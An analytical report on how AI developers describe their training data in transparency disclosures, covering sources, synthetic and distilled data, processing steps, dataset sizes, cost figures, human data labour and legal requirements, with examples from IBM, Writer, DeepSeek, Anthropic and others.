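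Even a developer that used the index's categories would have to make some arbitrary choices. Suppose that Alder, one of the imaginary developers from the first section, downloads Common Crawl and finds a page about repairing bicycles. Alder has a model rewrite the page as questions and answers, and then pays a contractor to check them. It could truthfully file the result under any of four headings:

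- It is a **public dataset**, because Alder downloaded Common Crawl. Anthropic files Common Crawl this way in Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), and the index does the same in one of its sample answers.
- It is **crawled data**, because Common Crawl's own crawler, CCBot, collected the page. The index's sample answer on crawling includes CCBot.
- It is **synthetic data**, because a model wrote the final text.
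- It is **new human-generated data**, because the index's category includes annotation as well as writing, and a contractor checked the answers.

The owner of the bicycle site would draw a different conclusion from each heading. "Crawled data" might lead them to block Alder's crawler, which never visited the site, when they needed to block CCBot. "Synthetic data" would suggest their page was not used. "Human-generated data" would suggest Alder had paid someone who knows about bicycles to write the answers.

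The choice affects totals just as much. Suppose Alder and its competitor Birch train on the same trillion tokens: 600 billion from original Common Crawl pages, 300 billion from rewritten ones, and 100 billion from books licensed from publishers. Alder sorts the data by where it started and reports 90% public data and 10% licensed. Birch sorts it by who wrote the final text and reports 60% public, 30% synthetic, and 10% licensed. A reader would think Birch depended heavily on synthetic data and Alder used none.

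The index partly avoids this problem by letting a company select several routes at once. If a model writes responses and people then rank them, for example, the company can select both human-generated and synthetic data. This works when the question is which methods a company uses, but not when it is what share of the data each one supplies. If Birch counted the rewritten pages as both public and synthetic, its figures would add up to 130%.

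To produce training data for Qwen3, Alibaba used one model to extract text from PDF documents and another to refine that text, which yielded trillions of tokens. The index team credited Alibaba with four sources of synthetic data, but the passage it quoted lists five models, including the one that extracted the PDF text. The team probably left that one out. If so, it treated the extracted text as ordinary documents, even though a second model had altered the wording.

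### Text written by another company's model

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Sources are especially hard to classify when the teacher belongs to a different company. For example, an answer written by an OpenAI model can enter a competitor's training data in several ways. The competitor can prompt the model directly, as the K2 Team did with GPT-OSS, and report the answer as synthetic data. It can download answers that someone else generated and report them as a public dataset. (The index's example of a public dataset for post-training is Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made with an OpenAI model.) Or it can crawl a page where someone posted the answer and report it as web data.

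DeepSeek's description of V3 includes the last of these cases. The company said it used only web pages and e-books, "without incorporating any synthetic data". It added that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. The two statements are consistent if "synthetic" means text that a developer generates for training, but not if it means any text that a model wrote. Other developers that crawl the web must also collect some model-written text, but the descriptions in the table don't mention it.

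DeepSeek was suspected of training its reasoning model, R1, on OpenAI's outputs. It replied that it had not intentionally included OpenAI's synthetic data in the last part of V3's pre-training. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI examples. He thought DeepSeek probably hadn't needed them, since other laboratories' attempts to replicate its method suggested that it worked well enough without them. Those attempts are decent evidence of what DeepSeek needed, but they only indirectly indicate what was in its data.

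Developers often don't make clear which models generated their synthetic data. In its first paper on R1, DeepSeek mentions "directly prompting models" to write detailed answers but doesn't name the models in that passage. The index team found that a later version, published in *Nature*, clarified the role of models such as V3. Google named the Gemini 1.5 and 2.X families as its generators, and Alibaba named several Qwen models. Anthropic's phrase "other models" most naturally suggests earlier versions of Claude but could also include other companies' models.

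A reader may also need to look outside the data section. Wan and colleagues ask about teacher models under "model dependencies", among the index's questions about the model itself. It makes sense to ask there as well as under synthetic data, because a student model can learn from a teacher without receiving any text from it. The teacher can supply its probabilities for each possible next token in an ordinary web page. The developer could then truthfully list only the web page as its data, even though the teacher influenced everything the student learned from that page.

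### Data inherited from a base model

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, which it had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It added thousands of worked examples before the main round of reinforcement learning, and also reused some of V3's post-training data. DeepSeek could answer a question about R1's training data by describing only what it added, or by describing everything since the start of V3. The index team gave no point partly because it wanted the full account, and partly because DeepSeek hadn't fully explained how it acquired the data used to turn V3 into R1.

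The reused data doesn't fit neatly into any of the index's categories, because DeepSeek already had it and didn't crawl, license or generate it again for R1. To classify it, a reader would have to find out how DeepSeek obtained it for V3. That is hard because the description of V3 mentions only web pages and e-books, while DeepSeek's general account of its training methods, which covers its models as a group, includes licensed datasets among the sources for pre-training. Perhaps DeepSeek licensed the e-books or used the licensed datasets for other models.

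Data sources are harder to trace when one company builds on another's model. DeepSeek lets anyone download R1, so a bank could train it further on customer emails and truthfully report those emails as its training data. The bank's model would still depend on the web pages and e-books used to train V3, the model underlying R1, and on whatever V3 learned from the OpenAI answers among them. The bank could name R1 as its starting point, but it couldn't list the pages because DeepSeek hasn't published them.

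## What do developers mean by data processing and data size?

Developers usually discard much of the data they obtain and alter much of the rest before training, so a list of sources doesn't show what the model was trained on. The 2025 Transparency Index has three questions about this processing: what methods a developer uses, what each method is mainly for, and how the developer carries it out. A developer might answer that it removes duplicates to stop the model memorising repeated text, and that it finds them by comparing digital fingerprints. Separate questions cover the size of the data and the languages and subjects in it.

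### The main operations

IBM lists eight processing steps in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, and Writer lists five in Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*. Together, the two lists cover most of the common operations.

Text extraction turns web pages and PDFs into plain text. IBM removes the formatting code from web pages and the headers and footers from PDFs.

For deduplication, IBM computes a fingerprint for each document and deletes documents whose fingerprints match exactly. To find near-copies, it uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of text fragments two documents share divided by the number of distinct fragments in the two together. Two news articles that share 90 of their 100 distinct fragments score 0.9. The developer Writer also compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so it may catch a paraphrase that shares few phrases with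 the original. Two developers can therefore both report "deduplication" even if one would delete a reworded article that the other would keep.

Quality filtering removes text that the developer expects to be of little use. For example, IBM drops documents if more than 90% of their lines are bullet points or if they have more than one symbol for every ten words. It also scores documents with a small language model trained on text of known quality.

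Developers also remove harmful or personal material. IBM screens for malware and for hate, abuse and profanity. Writer filters out toxic text and removes health information and other personal identifiers.

Rewriting changes a document's wording. Writer makes small changes, putting dates and legal citations into a standard form. NVIDIA made much larger changes when it paraphrased the web pages that later went into K2-Horizon.

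Neither IBM nor Writer lists mixing as a processing method, although both ran experiments to choose how much of each kind of data to include. Leaving it out is reasonable, because the index defines processing as a method that "substantively changes the content of the data", and mixing leaves each document unchanged. But mixing can double the weight of code or halve the weight of French, which probably affects the finished model more than reformatting dates does. The index's own sample answer also departs from the definition by including tokenisation, which doesn't change the content either.

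### Names, purposes and techniques

OpenAI and Anthropic give much shorter descriptions. The table compares the four companies' answers for the models in the 2025 index.

| Question | IBM | Writer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Eight steps | Five steps | "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks" | Cleaning and filtering, "including deduplication and classification" |
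| Purpose | One for each step | Five purposes, not matched to the steps | Reducing personal information | Withheld as proprietary |
| Technique | Tools for every step, thresholds for some | Same text as for methods | Its Moderation API and safety classifiers, for harmful content | Withheld as proprietary |
| Points | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

When asked for its data processing methods, OpenAI mostly described their purpose. It named tools only for handling harmful content, and Stanford CRFM records no mention of deduplication, though it would be surprising if OpenAI didn't do any. Anthropic named two methods, but one of them, "classification", could mean sorting pages by language, quality, subject or harmfulness. Stanford CRFM reports that the scorers also objected to the word "including" because it left them unsure whether the list was complete.

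Anthropic mentions removing duplicates, and OpenAI mentions removing personal information. Each company may also do the step that only the other mentions, so a reader can't conclude that either one skips it.

Google used the same sentence in all three of its answers for Gemini 2.5. In it, Google lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering, and gives the aims as reducing risk and making the data more reliable. Stanford CRFM gave a point for purpose but none for methods or technique.

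The detailed answers have gaps too. IBM gives the same purpose, improving data quality, for four of its eight steps, including text extraction and deduplication. It lists no step for removing personal information. Writer lists no step for extracting text, although it trained on 15 million scanned documents and must have extracted text from web pages. When a step is missing, the company may have skipped it, done it under another name, or thought it wasn't worth listing.

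The five purposes Writer lists all appear in the index's sample answer in almost the same words. One is to improve "evaluation integrity", which normally means removing test questions from the training data so that the model can't score well from memory. None of Writer's five methods obviously does this. Writer may have left out a method, or it may have borrowed the phrase from the sample without a matching step. As Wan and colleagues reported, the sample answers made companies' replies more uniform, but similar wording is weak evidence that the companies process data in similar ways.

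### Where acquisition ends and processing begins

The two largest public datasets IBM used are FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, which other organisations had already filtered from Common Crawl. IBM's eight processing steps cover only what IBM did afterwards. A developer that did all the filtering itself would have more processing to report, even if it ended up with identical text. Readers can look up how FineWeb was made only because IBM named it.

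IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes GneissWeb, a filtered dataset of 10 trillion tokens that IBM made for its Granite models. IBM gave the recipe to the Linux Foundation, and Common Crawl has published the GneissWeb annotations. Another developer could use the annotations to choose pages and truthfully name Common Crawl as its source, without mentioning that IBM's judgement of quality had shaped the selection.

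Data vendors also do some processing. Writer requires the companies that license data to it to meet privacy standards, such as masking personal information. It disclosed this in its answer about instructions to the people who create data, where someone researching data processing might not look. If all of a developer's suppliers masked personal information before delivery, the developer might have no masking step of its own to report.

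Developers can report the exclusion of web content as either crawling or processing. In its European summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) describes how its crawler respects paywalls, passwords and site owners' instructions under the heading of crawler behaviour. IBM removes material that came from web addresses on a blocklist and reports this as processing. Suppose Alder, an imaginary developer from earlier sections, tells its crawler to skip a site that hosts pirated books, while its competitor Birch downloads the site and later deletes its copy. Alder would report a crawling rule and Birch would report a filter. Neither would train on the books, but Birch would have copied them.

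Writer's director of product management said that the company trained its model Palmyra X5 entirely on synthetic data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Writer announces Palmyra X5 LLM with 1M-token context window* (2025). But in its answers to the index, Writer also lists public and licensed data, and says that it made synthetic data mainly for fine-tuning, a part of post-training. Both accounts could be true if Writer had a model rewrite the public and licensed text before training. However, Writer doesn't list such rewriting among its methods, so one of the accounts may be imprecise.

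### Four true sizes for one dataset

The size of a dataset depends on where in the pipeline the developer counts. Suppose Alder gathers 40 trillion tokens of text and keeps 12 trillion after processing. It then trains on all of that set once and on half of it a second time. Birch keeps the same text but uses a tokeniser that needs 20% fewer tokens for it.

| What the developer counts | Tokens |
|---|---|
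| Everything Alder gathered | 40 trillion |
| What Alder kept | 12 trillion |
| What Alder's model processed in training | 18 trillion |
| The same kept set, with Birch's tokeniser | 9.6 trillion |

All four figures are true and each is useful to somebody, although the largest is more than four times the smallest. A publisher worried about copying would want the 40 trillion figure, a researcher studying the variety of the data would want the 12 trillion, and anyone estimating the cost of training would need the 18 trillion.

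A 20% difference between tokenisers is realistic, because the K2 Team allowed for a gap that large between its smallest model and the others.

The index covers data "directly used in building the model", which rules out the 40 trillion. It doesn't specify whether to count repeated passes or which tokeniser to use, so the other three figures would all qualify. Developers can also round their answers to one significant figure. Alder's 12 trillion and Birch's 9.6 trillion would then both become 10 trillion, which happens to help here, but 18 trillion would become 20 trillion. The European Union's form uses broad bands instead, such as "less than 10,000 hours" of audio on the form that Google (2026) completed for Gemini.

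### What the published totals count

Wan and colleagues found that only Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed the size of their training data, and all of the totals are more complicated than they appear.

IBM reports that it trained Granite 3 8B on 12 trillion tokens. This could be the size of the dataset or the amount of text the model processed, but IBM's figures for computing power make it possible to check. A common rule of thumb, which Writer uses in its own answers, estimates the arithmetic operations needed for training as

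$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters active for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. With 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, this gives about 5.8 × 10²³ operations. IBM reports 5.66 × 10²³, which it worked out from the running time and measured speed of its processors. If the model had gone through a set of 12 trillion tokens one and a half times, the total would have been about 8.6 × 10²³. So IBM's 12 trillion almost certainly counts tokens processed, like Alder's 18 trillion. IBM doesn't disclose how many of them were repeats.

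Red Hat's *IBM's Granite foundation model* reports that IBM gathered 28.7 terabytes of data for version 2 of Granite 13B, an older model, and ended up with 2.5 trillion tokens usable for training. Because one figure is in bytes and the other in tokens, readers can't directly calculate how much data IBM discarded. At roughly four bytes per token, a common estimate for English, IBM would have kept about a third. The 2.5 trillion tokens also include the data for version 1, which IBM trained further on 1.5 trillion new tokens to make version 2. IBM could therefore have truthfully described version 2 as trained on 1.5 trillion new tokens or on 2.5 trillion in total.

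Meta reports about 40 trillion training tokens for Llama 4 Scout and 22 trillion for Llama 4 Maverick. It describes both models' data sources in the same words, so it isn't clear whether Scout was trained on more material or on the same material more times. Both totals also cover several media. Meta explains on its transparency pages that a token can be a word, part of a word or a piece of an image. The index calls for totals broken down by medium, but Meta received the point without providing that breakdown. The scorers' note in Stanford CRFM's report on Meta mentions only the 22 trillion. It would be a mistake to compare Scout's 40 trillion tokens with IBM's 12 trillion tokens of text, because an unknown part of Scout's total is images.

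Writer's answer is more informative because it gives separate figures: 4 trillion tokens of text for pre-training, 80 billion for fine-tuning, 20 million pairs of responses for teaching the model preferences, 200 million images with text, and the 15 million scanned documents. IBM's figure of 12 trillion is for pre-training alone, so it should be compared only with Writer's 4 trillion.

Writer's figure of 4 trillion tokens is harder to check than IBM's total. Writer reports that training took 340,000 hours of processor time on NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips. To process 4 trillion tokens in that time, each chip would have had to run about five times as fast as the speed IBM measured on its H100s. That is close to an H100's theoretical maximum for the usual kind of arithmetic, and an A100 is much slower. Writer may have used faster, less precise arithmetic for some of the work, or the hours may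 cover only part of the training. Either way, the token count and the hours probably don't have the same scope.

The K2 Team avoids some of this confusion by publishing both the size of K2-Horizon's shared corpus and the number of tokens its largest model processed in pre-training.

### Shares of languages and subjects

Only IBM and Writer earned the index's point for disclosing the languages in their data. IBM reports that its data is 80% English and 2.1% Spanish, and Writer reports 82% English and 5.3% Spanish. Multiplying these shares by the pre-training totals would give about 250 billion Spanish tokens for IBM and 210 billion for Writer.

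Neither number is safe to use. The index asks for shares of documents, and a Spanish document may be longer or shorter than average. IBM's size describes what the model processed, but IBM measured its language shares before it chose the final mix, and left out code. It could have used every Spanish document twice or dropped half of them without changing the 2.1%. Writer doesn't specify whether it measured its shares before or after mixing.

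The same problem affects the breakdown by subject, for which only IBM earned the point. Finance and business make up 40% of its documents and code makes up 7%, but these are again shares before mixing, so code could be a far larger share of Granite's training data.

### Did IBM and Writer really spend so differently?

Wan and colleagues interpreted the index's cost figures as attributing 40% of IBM's costs to data, 40% to computing for research and development (R&D), and 20% to the final training run. For Writer, they put the shares at 0% for data, 20% for R&D computing, and 80% for the final training run. Readers can check this interpretation against the companies' other answers.

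The $4 million that IBM reported for data processing is itself a computing cost. IBM calculated all its figures by multiplying hours of processor time by an assumed market price of $2.25 an hour. Writer would presumably have put the same spending under compute or R&D, the only two categories in its answer.

It is also possible to work out what IBM spent the $4 million on. In Stanford CRFM's report, IBM separately divides its computing among five activities, one of which is "data mixture". The final pre-training run for Granite 3 8B took 832,102 hours, or about $1.9 million at IBM's price. Scaling that cost by the share of each activity gives the following estimates:

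| Activity in IBM's computing answer | Share | Estimated cost | Category in IBM's cost answer | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | 37% | $4.3 million | Data processing | $4 million |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 17% | $2.0 million | Hyperparameter searches | $2 million |
| Pre-training | 16% | $1.9 million | Final pre-training run | $2 million |
| Post-training | 16% | $1.9 million | Post-training and its experiments | $2 million |
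| Miscellaneous | 14% | $1.6 million | None | None |

(Hyperparameters are training settings, such as how quickly the model adjusts to new examples.)

The estimates match the published costs so closely that "data processing" in one answer and "data mixture" in the other almost certainly mean the same thing. IBM mentions data-mixture experiments elsewhere in its answers, and these probably account for most of the $4 million. The eight steps that IBM describes as data processing may account for very little of it. Matching fingerprints and counting bullet points don't need the expensive chips that IBM priced, and IBM Research says its processing tools are designed to run easily on a laptop.

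Writer did the same kind of work. Stanford CRFM quotes Writer's list of the experiments behind Palmyra X5, which includes trials of data mixtures and tokenisers. Writer counted these as computing for R&D, so its 0% figure for data misdescribes the work it did, but nobody outside the company can work out the correct figure.

The 80% for Writer's final run is also doubtful. Wan and colleagues took Writer's $6 million for "compute" to mean the final training run, but at IBM's price, Writer's 340,000 hours would have cost about $770,000. Amazon's announcement of the model, *Writer releases new adaptive reasoning LLM Palmyra X5 with 1M context window*, gives the training cost as $1 million in GPUs, the chips used for training. If that refers to the final run, the run made up about 13% of Writer's total, compared with roughly 20% at IBM. The other $5 million of compute then went to something else,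 most likely experiments, and the two companies' spending would look fairly similar.

The figures are too rough to establish that it was. Writer also reports that all its experiments and training used 25 times as much computing as the final run. At IBM's price, that would cost about $19 million, more than three times what Writer says it spent on compute. Writer may have paid less per hour, or its estimate of total computing may include work that it left out of the cost.

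Neither company's answer is a full account of what its model cost. IBM calculated its total from processor time, which leaves out staff salaries and the licence fees it pays to at least three data suppliers. Writer doesn't specify whether its $1.5 million for R&D includes salaries. Neither company used the five categories in the index's sample answer, which are data acquisition, data processing, personnel, computing for R&D, and computing for the final run.

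## Where is human labour used, and why is it reported so unevenly?

People write, rank or check data at almost every step of the pipeline, but the cost figures from IBM and Writer don't show what either company spent on human labour. Developers report this work under several headings, and may not report it at all when someone else employs the workers.

### The work itself

People write many of the example answers that developers use in post-training. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* describes how annotators at AI21 Labs rate the model's responses for bias, contradictions, outdated facts and other faults. When a response rates poorly, the annotators write a better one for use in later training. They also compare each updated model with the previous version, so the same people produce training data and test the model.

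Developers usually count people's ranking of model answers as data labour, but sometimes report it under synthetic data because a model wrote the answers. AI21 mentions people choosing between its model's responses only when explaining the purpose of its synthetic data. Similarly, in the index report on DeepSeek, Stanford CRFM found no information for any of the three labour questions, but its entry on synthetic data quotes DeepSeek on "human annotators" who cleaned up model outputs for R1.

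Developers tend to report human work on filters under data processing. AI21 uses outside organisations to help filter its data, and DeepSeek combines algorithms with manual review to look for bias. Writer had people check how well its software removed personal information. The word "annotation" does not always mean human work. IBM lists scoring by a language model as the technique for its "instruction data annotation" step.

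Some of the work needs experts. According to Stanford CRFM, Writer's medical contributors attached codes to patient records, rewrote doctors' notes in plain language and checked whether drugs matched diagnoses. Its legal reviewers divided documents into clauses and obligations. Annotators of financial documents had to know accounting.

Experts also build reinforcement learning tasks and write their grading rubrics, but none of the eight companies compared below mentions this work in its answers on human-generated data. A task is partly text and partly software, so a developer could reasonably treat it as a software purchase.

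Red teaming is harder to classify. The *Generative AI Development Disclosure* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, presents expert red teaming as part of safety evaluation. Anthropic groups adversarial testing with preference selection, as work that helps improve its models. AI21 mentions outside red-teamers in its answer on data processing. It makes sense to call red teaming data labour if the developer later trains on the results, and testing if not. Amazon and AI21 don't specify whether they train on the results.

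Users also do unpaid work on the data. Someone who marks a chatbot's answer as wrong and explains why is doing much the same work as an AI21 annotator. In the index, this feedback counts as usage data, and companies are asked how they notify users. That is sensible, since most people give feedback for their own reasons. But a developer with millions of users could collect ratings this way and report far less labour than a competitor that hires 500 raters.

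### Who employs the workers

Suppose that 100 people spend a month ranking answers, and that Alder, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, trains on their rankings. Alder's truthful description depends on how it obtained them:

- If the 100 people are employees, Alder can report an internal team and no outside labour.
- If Alder hired them as freelancers, it can report paid contractors.
- If a vendor hired them for this project, Alder can report the vendor and add that it doesn't know what they earned.
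- If the vendor had already made the rankings and sells them to anyone, Alder can report licensed data and no new human work.
- If they are users of Alder's chatbot, it can report usage data.

The model learns the same thing in all five cases.

Stanford CRFM quotes IBM as having acquired no "net new human-generated data" for Granite, which earned IBM all three labour points. But IBM also licenses data from a supplier it calls "Scale", presumably Scale AI, which is known for selling human-labelled data. The index's notes give Scale AI as an example of a source of new human-generated data. IBM's answer can still be accurate, because the index counts data as new only if someone acquired it specifically for building the model. A dataset that Scale's workers had made earlier would not count as new, so their labour would not be covered either.

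IBM also generated synthetic data with "instruct" versions of Mistral's Mixtral models and Microsoft's Phi-3.5. Instruct models get extra training to follow instructions, often on examples or ratings from people. Any human work behind Mixtral and Phi therefore shaped Granite too, but IBM didn't commission it and may not know how much there was. Asking the suppliers might not help, because Mistral and Microsoft both reported in 2024 that they used no outside data labour for earlier models.

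### From seven questions to three

The first two editions of the index had seven indicators on data labour. The 2025 edition has three, which Wan and colleagues placed within the larger group on data acquisition.

| Subject | Points in 2023 and 2024 | Points in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer uses human labour, and where | 1 | None of its own (part of the question on acquisition methods) |
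| Who employs the workers, and which outside companies take part | 2 | 1, for the five largest sources |
| Instructions to workers | 1 | 1 |
| Pay, location and protections | 3 | 1 for all three together |

The new questions are more specific in some ways. For example, a company must give pay in dollars or local currency and disclose the instructions it gave to each source, including vendors. But combining pay, location and protections makes the result harder to interpret, because a company that describes its protections in detail but withholds pay gets the same zero as one that discloses nothing.

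Two other rules could leave a good deal of work unreported. The index covers only the five largest sources by volume, so it could omit a vendor that supplied a few thousand expensive expert problems if other vendors supplied far more cheap ratings. It also covers only countries with at least 25% of a source's workers, so a developer wouldn't have to name any country for a vendor whose workforce was split evenly across five.

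Stanford CRFM also seems to have become stricter about instructions. In 2023, Anthropic earned the point for Claude 2 with a research paper about earlier models. In 2025, CRFM gave no point for Anthropic's past papers on learning from human feedback because it wasn't clear that the instructions were still in use. The stricter standard is better, but Anthropic could lose the point under it without disclosing any less.

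### How one answer earned seven points

In the 2023 edition, Stanford CRFM reported an average score of 17% on data labour. The ten developers together earned 12 of a possible 70 points. BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOMZ, earned six, Meta and Anthropic earned two each, OpenAI and Stability AI earned one each, and the other five earned none.

The average score for data labour rose over seven months to 50% in 2024. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the rise to three developers that reported using no external data labour: Microsoft, Mistral, and the partnership of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow. Without those three, the average was 36%.

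The averages imply that the three developers each earned all seven labour points. Fourteen developers with seven indicators each could earn 98 points, so an average of 50% means about 49. The other 11 developers could earn 77, and 36% of that is about 28. That leaves 21 points for the three, which is the most they could earn and about 43% of all labour points awarded.

Scoring the answers this way can be defended because the index measures openness, and a developer that clearly reports having no outside workers has nothing more to disclose about their wages. But it counts a single fact seven times. A developer that hired annotators through a vendor would have to disclose their employer, countries, wages, instructions and protections to get the same score.

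It is also unclear what the answer means, because the index's papers describe it in three ways. Bommasani and colleagues refer in one passage to companies that use no data labour outside their own organisation, and in another to companies that use no data labour in building their models. A year later, Wan and colleagues wrote that several companies had clarified that "they do not use human labor" to create training data. A company whose own engineers wrote training examples could truthfully make the first statement but not the other two.

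Aleph Alpha, a German developer, also relied on its own employees, but reported in the same edition that they all worked in Germany and had the protections of German law. This is more useful than a statement that there was no outside labour, because it makes clear that people did the work.

The other developers did become more open. Without BigScience, the 2023 average would have been about 10%, so 36% for the remaining developers in 2024 is a real rise, even though the two groups differ. But of the developers that disclosed using outside data labour, only Stability AI gave wages. Several others gave general assurances, such as pay above the local minimum wage, that were too vague to earn a point.

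### What companies answered in 2025

The table compares the answers of eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition.

| Company | Points | Sources of new human-generated data | Instructions | Pay, location and protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 3 of 3 | Its own annotation team | Detailed description | Israel, $60,000 to $150,000, no specific protections |
| IBM | 3 of 3 | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
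| Writer | 2 of 3 | Web crawls and data partnerships | Detailed description | Not aware of suppliers' practices |
| Anthropic | 0 of 3 | Its own teams and unnamed vendors | None given | Wellbeing standards for vendors, no pay figures |
| Google | 0 of 3 | Withheld for security reasons | General guidelines | General guidelines |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 3 | No information found | No information found | No information found |
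| Meta | 0 of 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | 0 of 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The eight companies earned eight points in total, but only four came from describing work that people did. Of the other four, IBM earned three because it had no new human-generated data, and Writer earned one because it didn't know its suppliers' practices.

AI21's answer is the fullest, and the only one of the eight that gives a pay figure. Pay for its "data team members" ranges from $60,000 to $150,000, depending on role. The team could include engineers and managers as well as annotators, so an annotator's salary may be closer to $60,000 than to $150,000. The answer also covers only AI21's own staff. It gives no pay or location for the outside organisations that help filter its data, because AI21 reports them under processing.

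Writer's answers are difficult to reconcile. It lists web crawls as a source of new human-generated data, which is true only in the sense that people wrote the web pages, and the scorers gave the answer no point. In the next answer, Writer describes annotators from services similar to Upwork, who received detailed onboarding and feedback on their early work. Writer therefore trained these workers, or had somebody train them to its standards, but it reports that it doesn't know how third parties treat their employees.

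The amount of human work at Writer is also unclear. Writer reports that annotators ranked model outputs to teach the model preferences. Ranking all 20 million pairs of responses in its training data by hand, at one minute each, would have taken about 333,000 hours. Even at $10 an hour, that would have cost $3.3 million, more than twice what Writer reported for research and development. Most likely a model did much of the ranking or Writer obtained many of the rankings ready-made, although it may have left the wages out of its reported costs.

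Wan and colleagues decided in advance to accept "not aware" as an answer on labour practices. A company can't disclose what it doesn't know, and the admission is informative. But under this rule, a company that never asks its vendors about pay can score higher than one that sets conditions for them. Anthropic publishes wellbeing standards for the vendors that supply its crowd workers, and scored zero because it gave no pay figures, although the scorers acknowledged that the standards contain significant information about protections.

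OpenAI and Meta both withheld the information, but Stanford CRFM records that OpenAI names "human trainers" among its sources, so a reader knows that the work exists. Stanford CRFM records no mention of human annotation in Meta's list of acquisition methods. This omission proves little, because AI21 and Writer also leave annotators out of their lists of methods and then describe them a few questions later. Amazon was clearer and listed "human creation/ annotation" as one of its methods, according to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*.

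### Pay along the supply chain

Google and Anthropic both make general commitments about pay. According to Stanford CRFM, Google's answers refer to guidelines it developed with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. One of their five steps is to pay all workers above the local living wage. Google tried the guidelines on a few projects and later extended them to the wider organisation. It doesn't report whether the people who worked on Gemini 2.5 earned more than the local living wage, or which countries they worked in.

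Google withholds its sources of human data because details of training data could help attackers. This is a plausible reason not to name a vendor, since someone could try to plant bad data through it. It is a much weaker reason to withhold hourly pay rates, and Google doesn't give it as a reason for withholding them.

Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair and ethical compensation. Its contract requires vendors of crowd work to meet minimum expectations, but only to "consider implementing best practices" in its wellbeing standards, which is closer to advice. Because the contract applies to the vendor, a reader would need evidence from the vendor or its workers to know what happens in practice.

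The prices that Barber and Denain collected for reinforcement learning tasks, usually $200 to $2,000 each, are what a developer pays for the finished task, which may be very different from what the worker earns. Suppose a vendor charges $1,000 for a task that takes an expert ten hours. The expert could earn at most $100 an hour, but the vendor could pay $30 an hour and keep the rest for checking, software and profit. A developer could truthfully report either the price or the wage as the cost of human work.

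These prices therefore don't show whether Google and Anthropic are meeting their commitments. To check Google's, someone would need information its answers don't include: the worker's country, the living wage estimate Google uses there, and the worker's total earnings and hours, including any unpaid training or time spent waiting for tasks.

Ownership can also complicate the count. Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, after releasing Llama 4. If Scale's workers rank answers for a later Llama model, Meta could describe them as a vendor's workforce or as part of its own extended organisation. Under the 2024 index's approach, that choice could decide whether Meta had any outside labour to report.

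### What the law requires

In 2023, Stanford CRFM named data labour as one of the areas where policymakers most urgently needed to act. Governments have mostly not acted. In early 2024, "Foundation Model Transparency Reports" compared its proposed indicators with six government policies, including the EU AI Act and the US executive order on AI, and found that none of them required developers to disclose anything about data labour.

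The European Union's form for public summaries, which came later, has sections for public datasets, private datasets, crawled data, user data, synthetic data and other sources, but none specifically for paid human work. It also has no question about workers' pay, location or protections. Developers can still mention such work in their descriptions. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* includes "human-generated text" in a list that also covers public, partner and synthetic data. The phrase presumably means text that people wrote for OpenAI, since people also wrote most of the public data.

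California's law comes slightly closer because it requires developers to describe the types of any labels in their datasets. They must also disclose whether they bought or licensed any datasets and whether they cleaned or modified them. They don't have to disclose who did the labelling or cleaning. A developer could comply by reporting that its data includes ratings of helpfulness, without saying whether employees, a vendor's workers or its own users supplied them.

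## Why do developers not use the same descriptions?

Some mismatches between disclosures look accidental. IBM had nothing to gain by calling what was almost certainly the same spending "data mixture" in one answer and "data processing" in another. Others look deliberate, especially when a company stops publishing information it used to publish. There are at least five possible causes: developers build models differently, lack agreed definitions, write for different readers, keep the relevant facts in different places, or have reasons to be vague. Several can affect the same sentence in a system card.

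### Different ways of building a model

Developers sometimes describe their pipelines differently because the pipelines are different. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), Bria AI reports training its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, while the Polish project SpeakLeash made its Bielik model by fine-tuning a Mistral model. So Bria has no crawling to describe, and SpeakLeash can describe the data it added but probably not everything Mistral used. Developers also can't answer questions about steps they skip. For example, a team that goes straight from pre-training to post-training can't give the size of its mid-training data.

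Differences between developers' pipelines don't explain why their descriptions are inconsistent, because companies that do different things can still report them in the same way. If Bria reported that 0% of its data came from crawling and another developer reported 95%, the two figures would be comparable. Such differences also can't explain why IBM apparently counted its experiments with data mixtures as data processing, while Writer counted the same kind of work as research and development.

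### Missing definitions

Even within one company, people may use several names for one activity. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors suing Meta over copyright asked for the data the company had used to train its Llama models on handling intellectual property. In a 2025 order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted the plaintiffs' statement that this training goes by "fine-tuning, safety fine-tuning, mitigation training, or similar terms". Lawyers have a motive to list every possible term, because a narrow request lets the other side leave things out, but they would have less need to do so if the field had one settled name.

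It isn't clear what it means for training data to contain a book. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this an inherently fuzzy concept. A search for exact phrases would miss a translation or a paraphrase of the book. If two developers trained on the same paraphrased novel, one could truthfully report that its data includes the novel and the other that it doesn't.

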